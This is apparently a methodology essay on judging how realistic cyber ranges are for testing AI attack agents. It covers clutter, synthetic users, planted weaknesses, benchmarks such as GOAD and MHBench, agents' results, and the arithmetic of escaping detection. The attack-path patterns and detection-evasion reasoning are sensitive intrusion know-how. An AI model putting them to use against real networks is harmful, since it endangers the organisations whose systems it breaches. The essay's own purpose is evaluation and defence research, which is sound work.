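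By the same formula, a planted path can make a range too hard. If only one object among 3,000 lets the intruder continue, the intruder will check about 1,500 on average before finding it. A range with a single route may have only one such object at every step (k = 1), whereas a neglected real network would have several, each the result of a different mistake. An amount of clutter that is realistic when there are six weaknesses to find may therefore be unfair when there is only one.

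### Why the search is not random

An operator searches in order of priority rather than at random, looking first at the accounts with the most rights, the machines whose names suggest backups or administration, and the files whose titles mention passwords. Each discovery also changes the order. If the receptionist's folder contains a note about a new finance system, the operator goes to that system next.

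An intruder who can search by keyword can ignore most clutter. Suppose the engineering firm's file server holds 3,000 documents, and the intruder searches them for the word "password". If the search returns 40 documents, 3 of them useful, the intruder reaches the first useful one after opening about 10 on average (41/4), even in random order. If the builders filled the server with invented lunch menus and delivery notes, the search may return only the 3 useful documents, so the first one the intruder opens is useful and the other 2,997 cause no delay.

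Clutter slows an attacker only if it resembles what the attacker wants. At a real company, a search for "password" would turn up the password policy, training slides, complaints to the IT department, and passwords that expired years ago. The expired passwords are especially good clutter because an intruder has to try them to find out that they no longer work, and trying them leaves a record. A reviewer can check for this clutter without attacking anything, by running the obvious searches and counting how many results are plausible but useless.

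Ghanem described the real task as open-ended exploration in which an intruder may link several vulnerabilities and find that they lead nowhere. An intruder may spend hours on such a false lead, far longer than on an irrelevant file. Builders rarely have a reason to make one, because it takes as much work as a step of the real path and nobody will complete the range through it. They could start with an old account that has rights over a server holding nothing of value.

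### What clutter costs an agent

A language model reads much faster than a person, so long lists and full file servers may slow it down less. If each of the firm's 3,000 documents is 2,000 tokens long, reading them all takes 6 million tokens. That is about 8% of the 73.1 million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy. That run cost $168, so at the same average price per token, reading the documents would cost about $14. A person who spent one minute on each document would need 50 hours.

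The advantage shrinks at larger scales. Reading a million documents of the same length would take 2 billion tokens, about 27 times that median run, and cost roughly $4,600. An agent on a large company's file server would have to search and choose what to read, as a person does. A model can also work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that has read thousands of documents must summarise or discard most of them, and may lose a detail it needs later.

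SpecterOps also claims that condensed scenarios suit AI models' short-term memory and that current models struggle on networks the size of a real company's. This is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells larger ranges. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy neither confirms nor refutes the claim, because that network was small and had no legacy clutter.

Some evidence comes from a live network, where Lin and colleagues found that agents had advantages over professionals in systematic enumeration (methodically listing everything on a network) and in attacking several targets in parallel. But the agents also reported more false positives, or weaknesses that weren't there, and struggled with graphical interfaces.

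False positives could cancel much of the benefit of fast reading. In the example of 3,000 objects with 6 useful ones, an intruder looks through about 428 useless objects before finding a useful one. Suppose a person spends a minute on each, mistakes one in a hundred for a lead, and wastes 20 minutes on each mistake. The search takes about 8.6 hours, including about 1.4 hours lost to mistakes. Suppose an agent spends three seconds on each object but mistakes one in ten for a lead, and wastes 10 minutes on each mistake. Looking takes 21 minutes and the mistakes take more than 7 hours, for a total of about 7.5 hours. These figures are invented, but they show how mistakes could take up most of the agent's time. If it mistook only one in fifty, the total would fall to about 1.8 hours.

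An agent that pursues several leads at once would recover some of that time. ARTEMIS, Lin and colleagues' agent system, can start as many sub-agents as it needs and automatically triages suspected vulnerabilities. Testers will not learn how well such a system's triage works if the range contains nothing misleading.

So 500 plausible files may test an agent better than 50,000 meaningless ones. To check whether clutter makes a difference, builders could run the same agent on the same attack path with and without it. If the agent takes the same time and succeeds equally often, either the clutter adds no difficulty or the agent is good at ignoring it. An operator could probably tell which by reading the logs.

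### Manufacturing old accounts

A real company's directory would be the best source of realistic clutter, but companies rarely share them. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024), a paper on where defenders should place decoys, uses synthetic data, citing the sensitivity of real directory data. It relies on two programs, DBCreator and Adsimulator, which generate directories as graphs, with accounts, computers and groups as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. Of the two, Adsimulator gives the user more control over features such as security groups and the units into which a company sorts its accounts.

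The generated directories can be very large. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) tuned Adsimulator to imitate a real university's directory at full size, producing a graph with 137,207 nodes and 1,410,679 edges, or about ten edges per node. Its experiments used only three types of edge, which recorded group membership, administrator rights over computers, and where users were logged in. Scaling up the program's default settings by a factor of five or ten, as the paper did for two other graphs, makes a directory bigger but no more like a real organisation's.

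A graph may match a real directory in size but still differ in ways that matter to an attacker. A real company's permissions reflect its history. An engineer who covered for the administrator in 2021 may still have the administrator's rights, and a whole department may have access to a server because one person once needed it urgently. A generator that assigns rights at random can produce a realistic number of excessive permissions, but it can't easily produce these patterns. On a real network, the reason an account has its rights often suggests where an operator should look next, but randomly assigned rights have no such reason behind them.

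These generators also produce only static snapshots of a directory, as *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* notes. To model a directory that changes over time, the paper replaces the generated login edges with events from separate authentication data. The timing of the logins can then be realistic, but the procedure does not ensure that a login fits the user's job. A receptionist might log in to database servers at three in the morning. This may not matter much for an algorithm that searches for paths through a graph, but an operator would notice it and probably waste an hour investigating the account.

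All of this is data about a network, so a range builder still has to create the accounts in a working directory, spread their dates over several years, and put files in their folders.

### Manufacturing people

Simulated users supply the live activity. GHOSTS, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, runs them from a central program. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a team using it on an imitation of an industrial site. The team first worked out each user's role, what they would realistically know, when and for how long they would act, and whom they would deal with. It then scripted five roles: an ordinary user and a victim user in the office, the same pair on the industrial side, and a user in the engineering department. The simulated users emailed each other. The latest version of GHOSTS can also use generative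 AI to decide what users do, which makes their behaviour different each time.

The team separated human activity from the normal operation of the site's equipment and from background noise. Builders of office networks could use the same division, because a range with simulated staff but no overnight backups or software updates would have no activity after six in the evening. An agent keeps working after that, so it might spend most of its run on an idle network.

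User simulators differ in how much of their behaviour is random. The simulator in *ACTING* (2026), a platform for joining several ranges, follows a timetable that trainers set beforehand, listing the users, their roles and a time for each action. Some users behave well, some attack, and some do neutral things such as creating files and browsing the web. Trainers can change the timetable during an exercise. *Droids*, the simulator in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026), varies the timing at random, and its users visit web pages and file servers with set probabilities.

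A fixed timetable of user activity makes ten runs easier to compare, since every agent meets the same events at the same times. Random timing is more realistic, but it adds luck to results that already vary widely. Testers can get some of the realism and keep some of the comparability if they randomise the activity once and replay it in every run, or if they record the random choices so a reviewer can check whether an agent succeeded because a simulated user happened to log in. Changing the timetable by hand halfway through is useful for teaching but would spoil the comparison.

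The emails and documents that simulated users produce also affect realism. Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, treated user activity as a key to making an environment for studying attackers credible. They used models that generate conversations and documents to help prepare scenarios that stay coherent across the whole network. Current language models can write any number of plausible emails, but keeping them consistent with the rest of the network is still difficult. If the finance manager's emails mention a server that doesn't exist, an agent may spend an hour looking for it. A real network would contain that false lead only if the server had once existed.

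Dey and colleagues operated each workstation through an external agent. This may be better for a range that tests attackers, because anyone who takes over a workstation can see a simulator installed on it. An intruder who finds a program called "human" in the list of running software can tell that the network is simulated, and if the program stores its simulated users' passwords, the intruder also gains an unrealistic advantage. Testers can tell the AI agent being tested to ignore such programs, as long as the instruction doesn't reveal anything else.

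### Testing whether simulated people look real

Lamp and colleagues tried to measure how human a simulated user looks. They recorded connections on a university network over three terms, noting when each connection happened, how long it lasted and how much data it moved, but not its contents. They trained a neural network to distinguish devices used by people from automated ones, based on a day of activity divided into minutes. It was right about 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the term.

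Lamp and colleagues then tested the Human Plugin for Caldera, MITRE's attack-simulation tool. The plugin imitates a person browsing the web and typing commands, and other projects had already used it to generate office-like traffic. Lamp and colleagues ran it with its default settings on 14 virtual machines and had the neural network score each day's activity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as human. The average was 0.24 to 0.31, depending on which term's data had trained the network. At 3:31 p.m., for example, the simulated users did very little, while people's computers tended to make many connections and move a lot of data. When the researchers made the simulated users stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for a meeting or a break, the scores rose for all three versions of the network.

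The low scores may exaggerate how badly the plugin imitates people. It ran on a server version of Linux, and the neural network had learned to classify server clusters and some virtual machines as non-human, so some of the gap could come from the machines. Adding pauses improved the scores on the same machines, so behaviour accounts for at least part of the gap. However, Lamp and colleagues chose the pauses after studying what their neural network responded to, then used the same network to measure the improvement. The simulated users came closer to what the network had learned about people at one university, which may differ from what an operator expects in an office.

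The score also measures connections across the whole network, which Lamp and colleagues recorded from a central sensor and an intruder on a single laptop mostly can't see. The intruder sees who is logged in, which files changed recently and whether anyone replies to an email. A simulator could score well on connection records while every mailbox is empty, or score badly even though its users leave the same sessions and documents as a real office. The score is more relevant to a range with defenders, who watch connections and have to pick out the attacker's.

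Even so, sellers usually don't provide a score. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) reports that Cloud Range, a training company, has opened a range for testing AI agents with "realistic enterprise environments" and "complex traffic generation". The announcement gives no measurement of either. Traffic can be complex without resembling that of a real office. MITRE's plugin had already been used in multi-million-dollar research projects when Lamp and colleagues found that its simulated users looked more like printers than people.

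## Checking privilege escalation and lateral movement: are the weaknesses like real ones?

Weaknesses on a company's network usually exist because somebody needed a printer to work or an old program to run, and nobody cleaned up afterwards. The builder of a range adds them deliberately, so an operator who exploits one has to judge whether it resembles those leftovers closely enough for an agent to face the same problem as a real intruder.

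### Where real weaknesses come from

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) test the defences of government bodies and private organisations. NSA and CISA (2023) lists the ten misconfigurations their teams found most often in large organisations. CISA's assessors alone had examined more than 1,000 network sections. The list covers default settings, administrator rights mixed with ordinary user rights, poor monitoring inside the network, poor separation between its parts, missing updates, ways round login controls, weak multi-factor login, loose permissions on shared folders, careless handling of passwords, and a lack of limits on which programs can run.

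Many real weaknesses begin as a convenience. For example, an office scanner may store the login of a powerful account so that staff can send documents straight to a shared folder. If nobody has changed the scanner's factory password, anyone who logs in to the scanner can use that account. Administrators often give one account several roles, so it has the combined rights of all of them. People in a growing company change jobs and keep the permissions of the old one, which NSA and CISA call privilege creep. Mergers probably create weaknesses in a similar way, when administrators hurriedly link the two companies' networks so that staff can work together, then leave the link in place because removing it might break something.

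Weaknesses that arise like this tend to repeat, because one decision usually affects many machines or people. NSA and CISA describe a team that took 12 hours to crack more than 80% of the users' passwords in an Active Directory. A single lax password policy could explain that. The weaknesses also have a business reason, so someone would complain if an administrator removed them. Most of them probably don't help an attacker, since a permission that nobody withdrew may apply to a server that holds nothing of value.

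A builder can't tell from the list how many weaknesses to include. NSA and CISA do not rank the ten or say what share of networks had each one. A builder could put all ten into a network of ten hosts and truthfully say that each is common. An operator who has worked inside dozens of companies' networks has at least a rough idea of how many to expect.

### What CISA's team found in a real organisation

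CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team assessment that CISA ran for about three months at the request of an American critical-infrastructure organisation. The red team began with no knowledge of the organisation's network.

The team first sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the team's programs, but a technical control the team hadn't known about stopped them from working. The team then found a small program on a public web server that let them run commands on it. An outside tester had probably left the program behind after an earlier exercise. The account it ran under had more rights than it needed, so the team soon controlled the server.

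From there the team could reach shared storage containing the personal folders of hundreds of users. A default setting would have kept the team from reading all of those folders, but the organisation had changed it to accommodate several old systems. The folders held 61 private keys (files that work like passwords) and a file with a valid domain login in plain text. Two of the accounts that the keys opened had full control of hundreds of servers.

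About two weeks after getting in, the team took over a domain controller. It had noticed 42 other hosts with a setting that makes a machine store the login tickets of everyone who connects to it, and it needed to take over only one of them. The team got into that host with a certificate from the same shared storage. The certificate had no password, and its file name suggested which host it belonged to.

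Other efforts failed. The team took over some administrators' workstations and waited several weeks in case somebody moved one to a more sensitive network, but as far as the team knew, nobody did. It also never found a path to the network that held the industrial equipment.

The first weakness, outdated software on the web server, also had a history. Security staff had warned management about it, and management had accepted the risk. Staff later put a protective filter in front of the server but left it in a mode that monitored traffic without blocking attacks.

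One odd weakness, such as a forgotten hacking tool on a public web server, is poor grounds for rejecting a range. A reviewer would probably call it contrived, but real networks contain contrived-looking things too. CISA, for example, found what appeared to be passwords in the description fields of Active Directory accounts, where every user in the domain could read them.

This account covers only one organisation. CISA publishes such accounts to teach lessons, and an assessment in which the team made no progress would teach fewer. But CISA says that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in its red-team engagements, so at least the outcome was ordinary.

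### What changes when a builder plants the weaknesses

A builder works backwards from the attacker's goal and places each weakness once, where the attacker needs it to take the next step. Builders also have a reason to make each weakness a different kind, since that tests more skills.

At the engineering firm with ten hosts, the administrator had used one password on all four laptops. A builder who only wants the intruder to get from the reception laptop to the engineer's might set that password only on those two. The route to the designs would still work, but at the real firm the password would also open the administrator's own laptop, which might lead straight to the domain controller. An operator who finds one careless setting looks for other places where the same person was careless. In a range with only one fault of each kind, an agent gains nothing by doing this.

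An operator can ask the following questions about each step of an attack on the range. The second column gives the answers for the organisation that CISA's team attacked, and the third gives answers that would suggest the weakness was planted.

| Question | The organisation CISA attacked | A planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Would this setting survive here? | Yes, several old systems depended on it | Nothing on the network needs it |
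| Does the same fault appear elsewhere? | 42 hosts stored other people's login tickets | Only on the host that the path goes through |
| Is there more than one route? | Emails failed, the web server worked, and the keys opened many servers | If the agent misses one weakness, it can't continue |
| Does network separation matter? | It was poor in most places, but the team never reached the industrial equipment | The agent can reach everything, or crosses one barrier at the intended point |
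| Do credentials lie where people would leave them? | In personal folders and account descriptions, among many others | Alone in an otherwise empty folder |

Reviewers can easily answer the first question too strictly, because a company can have modern endpoint protection and still keep such a weak setting. The organisation in CISA's account had both, and NSA and CISA report that these misconfigurations also occur in organisations with mature security. A better test is whether anyone on the simulated network would lose something if an administrator fixed the fault. For example, if an old payroll program needs the weak setting, the range should contain that program.

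Having the same weakness on many hosts can greatly raise an attacker's chances. If an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over any one host with the weakness, and 42 hosts have it, the chance of taking over at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.95⁴²). This assumes that the chances are independent, which they often aren't, since one administrator may protect all 42 in the same way.

### Counting routes

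A large organisation may have billions of attack paths, according to SpecterOps (2026), which sells help with finding them. Path counts grow very quickly because the options at each step multiply, so a high count doesn't show that a real network is much easier to attack than a range with one planted path. Suppose 1,000 employees can each log in to any of 100 shared computers. On each computer an intruder could steal the login of any of 10 support staff, all of whom can administer the same backup server, and from that server the intruder could take over the domain. This makes 1,000 × 100 × 10, or a million, attack paths. They all go through the backup server, so securing it would remove them all.

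The number of routes that share no step is more informative. According to Menger's theorem in graph theory, it equals the smallest number of steps a defender would have to remove to cut the intruder off from the goal. In the example, that number is one. This count is only a rough guide, because the theorem treats each step as possible on its own, while real steps often need two things together, such as a password and a machine that accepts it.

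The million paths still help the intruder in the early stages, where there are many ways to continue. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of spotting any given weakness. If each step has one weakness, the agent finishes about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each step has three weaknesses, any of which will do, it finishes about 92% of the time ((1 − 0.2³)¹⁰). The second figure is probably too high, because an agent that lacks a skill may miss all three, but the gap is still large enough that a reviewer should count the alternatives at each step, especially where agents get stuck.

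### A path that nobody planned

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives an unusually clear view of natural weaknesses, because the engineers who built the system could explain what each one was. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy (a separate duplicate for trying out changes) of the institute's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a development machine and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

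AISI used the models in three ways. In one, a model only read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of the faults were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate trade-offs, and others were harmless because of a protection elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start but became the most laborious because senior engineers had to spend so much time sorting the reports.

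In one of the other two, an agent worked on its own in the staging copy. In the other, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both approaches uncovered the same flaw in how the platform separated its users. Exploiting it took a chain of five independent steps, and let an ordinary user access other people's work without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

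The chain has only five steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, though the goals differ. This suggests that a range doesn't need a long chain to resemble a serious weakness. Builders can learn just as much from the harmless faults. At the engineering firm, the receptionist's account might have the right to change files on the backup server, while a firewall blocks her laptop from connecting to it. An agent would have to notice the right, work out that it can't use it from the laptop, and remember it in case it later reaches a machine that can connect. A range doesn't test this if all its planted weaknesses work.

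The case is a limited model for ranges. AISI did not publish how many reports turned out to be harmless, and a cloud platform built by a government institute's own engineers has a different history from an office network that has been through four administrators and a merger.

### Game of Active Directory

Many researchers now test agents on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free lab originally used for training. Palmer and Chen, in *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, write that researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense created it and built in the faults that common Active Directory attacks need. Palmer and Chen use it to check whether their rules detect those attacks. It suits that purpose very well, because a tester wants the attack to work every time.

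GOAD runs real Windows servers with a real Active Directory, so an attacker's mistakes have real consequences. Happe and Cito (2025) chose it partly for this reason, arguing in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that synthetic tests often ignore accounts locked by wrong passwords and server crashes that close off attack routes. GOAD also imitates a few users through periodic network activity, which some attacks depend on. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) calls GOAD closer to a real company's Active Directory than testbeds that use single hosts or containers, but concludes that existing networks of several hosts are too small, simple and static to support general claims about large companies.

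GOAD's mechanisms are therefore realistic, but the number and placement of its weaknesses are not. The version that Happe and Cito used has three domains on five servers. Three of those servers are domain controllers, compared with only one host in ten at the engineering firm. An intruder in GOAD who moves to another server at random has a good chance of reaching one that controls a whole domain, and has no ordinary laptops to search through.

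GOAD's weaknesses are also packed closely together, because the lab is meant to teach students a wide range of attacks. An agent that tries the standard techniques in almost any order will soon find one that works. On a company's network most of them would fail, and the agent would have to work out which one applied. Success on GOAD is therefore better evidence that an agent can carry out the techniques than that it can tell where they will work.

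Even the account names help the attacker, because they come from characters in a television series. One published walkthrough compiled its list of usernames from the Internet Movie Database. Happe and Cito gave their agent a similar list to stand in for the research on employees that an intruder would do beforehand.

### What agents' results on GOAD show

In 2025, Happe and Cito's prototype, which used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan, compromised some accounts in GOAD without human help. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) reported much stronger results from a program of only 630 lines that starts from an assumed breach, with control of one Linux machine on the network. They ran it five times each with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Every run took over at least one domain, and each model took over all three domains in three of its five runs.

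| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that took all three domains | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accounts compromised per hour | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Cost per hour | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Cost per account | $0.11 | $0.74 |

Opus 4.7 gained a new account about every 95 seconds on average. Active Directory may explain part of this speed, since an intruder who takes over a domain controller can collect the credentials of everyone in the domain at once. CISA's team needed about two weeks to reach that point, though it also had to avoid defenders. NSA and CISA mention another team that took over a domain in less than a working day after deceiving an employee whose account had administrator rights. The pace on GOAD is therefore possible on a real network, but an operator wouldn't expect it on most.

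Happe and Cito compare GOAD to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized firm and conclude that it leaves little room to measure further progress. The comparison fits GOAD's flat layout, but a neglected firm would probably have a few kinds of fault repeated everywhere, while GOAD has many kinds on a handful of servers. The conclusion about progress is slightly too strong. Neither of the two models reached 100%, and their equal scores of three successes in five runs do not show that they are equally good, because the Wilson interval for that score goes from about 23% to 88%. The models also differed in speed, although it varied a lot from run to run.

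Companies that sell attack tools make stronger claims. In *NodeZero Solves GOAD*, the security company Horizon3 says its automated tool solved the laboratory in 14 minutes and that human experts take 12 to 16 hours, which would make the tool roughly 50 to 70 times as fast. It calls GOAD the closest thing to a real company's Active Directory under attack, and presents the result as a proxy for how real attacks work. But experts spend much of their time in an unfamiliar network working out what is wrong with it, and a tool that quickly tries every well-known fault has a large advantage in a laboratory whose builders put those faults there. The tool might be just as fast at a careless company, but it might find nothing at one that has fixed those faults.

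### When the solutions are public

GOAD's makers publish its layout and weaknesses, and other people have published walkthroughs, so a model may have been trained on the solutions. Happe and Cito (2025) searched the logs for agent actions with no visible basis, such as using one of the lab's well-known passwords before finding it, and found none.

This check would catch only the crudest use of memory. A model that remembered which server was weakest could go there first, and its log would look like a good operator's. The result also applies only to o1 and GPT-4o. Later models have had more chance to learn about the laboratory, because more people have written about it.

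Dreadnode, a company that develops AI agents for attack and defence, dealt with part of this problem in its own modified version. A program generates copies of the laboratory with new passwords and new names for the domains, machines and people. Passwords from a walkthrough don't work in these copies. But every attack path is kept, so a model that has memorised how the faults connect could still benefit.

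Dreadnode's version is also denser than the original, with many excessive permissions and, by the company's count, about 300 basic routes through it. This gives Dreadnode the large variety of attacks it wants for training and testing AI defenders, but makes the laboratory even less like an ordinary company. An agent can find its first password in the description of a user's account, which is one of the places where CISA found passwords in the real organisation, although this fault looks particularly artificial.

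### Networks modelled on known breaches

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) based *MHBench*, a set of 40 test networks with 22 to 50 hosts each, on public reports of real attacks, standard network layouts and earlier research. They built 10 of the networks by hand and generated the other 30 with a program.

The program first creates two to four subnets of 7 to 15 hosts and connects some of the subnets. It then picks the hosts that the attacker must reach, draws a path to each of them, and assigns a random weakness to every step of the path. Finally, a checker confirms that every goal is reachable. Each weakness exists only because the attack path needs it. Two hosts have the same fault only by coincidence, whereas in a company, two servers that the same person set up would probably share it. Connected subnets allow all traffic in both directions, so the firewalls never allow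 one service and block another. Most of the 40 networks have only one successful attack path.

Singer and colleagues tested several systems on these networks without any defenders. In their own system, Incalmo, a language model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a subnet or moving to another host, and conventional programs carry them out. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo obtained at least one target host or file in 37 of the 40 networks, but every target in only 9. The best of the other systems, in which the same model wrote its own commands, obtained at least one target in 3 networks. The standard for partial success was generous, since a system needed to obtain only one target in one of five attempts.

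These results are from 2025, and models have improved since. *MHBench* is still in use. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes hour-long attacks by two models on eight *MHBench* scenarios, in which only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack. The gap between 37 and 3 is still informative about the weaknesses, because both systems faced the same ones. Incalmo did better largely because its programs could reliably carry out standard attacks on publicly known faults. Those programs would help less with the unintuitive mistake on AISI's platform, which no library of known attacks describes.

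Incalmo's three failures came in networks where firewalls hid some hosts from the outside, so the attacker had to scan once from outside and again from a captured machine. According to Singer and colleagues, the system did not seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. A flat laboratory like GOAD could not have exposed this weakness.

Some of the hand-built networks are as artificial as the generated ones. In one, every host holds the credentials for another, so the 25 hosts form a chain. In another, all 25 hosts sit on a single network and an attacker can break into any of them directly. Singer and colleagues adapted both layouts from earlier research. An operator would not recognise either as a company's network.

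Their copy of Equifax's network is much more convincing. In 2017, intruders broke into the credit-reporting company through web servers with a known flaw, found a file of plain-text credentials, and used it to take data from 48 databases. The copy has two vulnerable web servers, and the file is on one of them, chosen at random. In one run, Incalmo first broke into the server without the file, then went back for the other. The 48 databases preserve some of the repetition of a real network, since one carelessly stored file exposes all of them. A smaller version in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has only six hosts and loses most of that repetition.

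Singer and colleagues call *MHBench* a best effort from public sources. For the Equifax copy, they assumed that every credential in the file opened a database, because the public reports don't give the number of unrelated credentials. The real intruders may have had to sort useful credentials from useless ones, which the copy doesn't require.

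## Checking whether anyone is defending the network

Nobody defended the networks on which Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo, so an agent that found a file of passwords could try them all without consequence, even if most failed. On a company's network, failed logins leave a record that somebody may read. An operator reviewing a range therefore also has to find out what happens when an attacker does something conspicuous.

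### Four levels of opposition

On an undefended range, nothing responds to an attack. The attacker can scan every machine and guess passwords all day, so it makes sense to try everything that might work, in any order. AISI acknowledged that its ranges were undefended, without even a penalty for setting off alerts, when it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI repeated the warning when it tested GPT-5.5. Results from an undefended range can show that an agent can chain attack steps or take over a firm with equally little protection.

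On some ranges, software records what the attacker does and raises alerts, but nobody reads them during the test. The attacker has no reason to behave differently than on an undefended range, so the success rate should be about the same. But testers can also report how conspicuous the agent was, for example that it set off 40 alerts before it reached the file server. Ghanem also saw such logs as a way to teach defenders what an agent's activity looks like on a network. The logs can't show whether a company would have caught the agent, because that depends on who would have read the alerts.

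Automatic endpoint protection blocks some actions and may lock an account or cut a machine off from the network without a person's approval. An attacker can now lose a tool or an account partway through an attack, and has to work out whether an action failed because of the defence or a mistake. An agent that succeeds has shown that it can take over a network that runs this product with these settings while nobody is watching. Many smaller firms probably rely on automatic protection with nobody watching.

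The settings matter as much as the product. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) counts more than 100 baseline settings in Microsoft's endpoint product and notes that Microsoft advises companies to run each rule in log-only mode for 30 days before letting it block anything. A company may therefore own a good product while some of its rules only log activity. The same is true of a range, so a reviewer should ask for the list of settings.

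At the highest level, people or AI agents read the alerts and respond by resetting passwords, disconnecting machines or blocking addresses. The attacker can't assume that a password that worked an hour ago still works, and has to weigh the possible gain from each conspicuous action against the risk of losing access. Results from a range can support a claim about a typical defended company only if the range has this level of defense and its defenders are about as good as the company's.

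An operator can check a range's actual level of defence by setting off an alert on purpose. A sensible start is the harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as malicious so that customers can check that their software is running. The operator can then do something that any security team ought to question, such as logging in to the finance server from the reception laptop at night, and time the response. If nobody has reacted after a day, the range has logging at most, even if its documentation describes a security operations centre.

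### The chance of going unnoticed

Suppose defenders notice each conspicuous action with probability p, and that whether they notice one action has no effect on whether they notice another. The chance that n actions all go unnoticed is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each conspicuous action (p = 0.02), an attacker who takes 50 such actions goes unnoticed about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and one who takes 200 goes unnoticed about 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). By the 35th action, the defenders are slightly more likely than not to have noticed something. A long chain of steps is therefore much more dangerous for the attacker on a watched network, even if no single step is especially risky.

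In practice, however, detections aren't independent. If the defenders' software has no rule for a particular action, it will probably miss that action every time, and if it has a good rule, it will probably catch the first attempt. Companies also differ. Suppose that half of them watch nothing and the other half notice each action with probability 0.04. The average is still 0.02, but the chance of getting through 200 actions unnoticed is now about 50% instead of 1.8%, because the attacker always goes unnoticed at the companies that watch nothing. An agent's results on one well-watched range would be little help in predicting how it would do at those companies.

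Once defenders notice one odd login, they look harder at the next. This doesn't affect how long the attacker goes unnoticed, but it makes everything the attacker does afterwards more difficult. A range where an alert has no effect on how closely anyone looks at the next one would make a clumsy attack too easy.

The formula also assumes that an attack ends when it is noticed, but an alert changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres, which found that analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and that about 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. If analysts act on only one in ten of the alerts that an attacker causes, p effectively falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and 200 actions bring no response about 67% of the time.

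Defenders have a much easier job on a range without ordinary users, because nearly every alert comes from the attacker. A range with defenders but no everyday activity may therefore be harder to attack than a real company's network. An operator who finds a security team on a range should ask how many false alarms it deals with.

The response also takes time. In one test described below, an AI defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and took another 16 to shut it out. Claude Opus 4.7 gained an account about every 95 seconds on the undefended GOAD laboratory. At that pace, an agent would gain about 30 accounts in those 48 minutes.

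### Alert penalties

Testers who can't afford a security team can imitate one in the scoring. An alert penalty is a rule that lowers an agent's score when it does something that would alert defenders. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each alert:

score = steps completed − λ × alerts,

where λ is the number of steps that one alert costs.

Suppose one agent completes all 32 steps of a range and sets off 40 alerts, while another completes 20 steps and sets off 2. If λ, the number of points deducted per alert, is 0.1, the first agent wins by 28 to 19.8. If λ is 0.5, it loses by 12 to 19. The order changes at about 0.32, and testers can't determine from the network whether λ should be above or below that. They would do better to publish the steps and alerts separately and let readers decide how much an alert matters.

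Testers can instead stop the run after a certain number of alerts, as if the defenders had thrown the attacker out. This is closer to what a real attacker faces, and the result is easy to explain, for example that the agent got to step 14 before the third alert. But it assumes the security team always reacts to the third alert and never sooner. Testers could make the team less predictable by ending the run with some probability at each alert, but the results would then depend more on luck.

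An agent also needs to know about the penalty beforehand if testers want to measure whether it can be careful. Applying the penalty to the logs afterwards shows how conspicuous the agent is when it has no reason to be careful. Both are worth measuring, but a report that gives a penalised score should state which one the score measures.

All of this depends on reliable records. *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker*, from the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes an index that scores models on network traffic, machine logs and intrusion alerts instead of on the models' own claims. This is sensible, but such records can be badly misleading, as a test with a commercial security product shows.

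### A commercial product on the range

Prinos and Brush tested AI agents that adjust a company's defences on an eight-host version of GOAD. The network was protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product that includes endpoint protection. In each round, an AI agent chose which of the product's rules to switch on, and then NodeZero, Horizon3's automated attack tool, attacked the network. The agent received the results before the next round. Prinos and Brush ran 20 attacks over nine days.

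Both of them work for Horizon3, which has an interest in showing that endpoint products miss attacks. But their three lessons are mostly about how hard the product was to measure, and would probably apply to another attacker too.

The product's telemetry, the records it collects about activity on each machine, is more useful to analysts than to researchers. For some rules, the product reports a given process at most once an hour and gives the time of the first occurrence. Prinos and Brush found that ordinary Windows activity, not the attacker, had triggered the 55 blocks logged by one rule against password theft (they say most of the blocks in one place and all of them in another), so those blocks can't be read as a 15% success rate against NodeZero's 370 attempts. A rule against running commands on other machines logged 47 blocks against 66 attempts, and may have stopped more than it reported.

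NodeZero's logs contained 15 actions that the product had apparently stopped, but 2 of them were missing from the blocks that the product reported. Prinos and Brush give this as 13%, but with only 15 cases the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 38%.

If testers had based a penalty on the number of alerts from this product, they would have penalized the attacker for things that Windows did and missed some of the attacker's own actions. Testers also need the attacker's log so that they can match each alert to an action.

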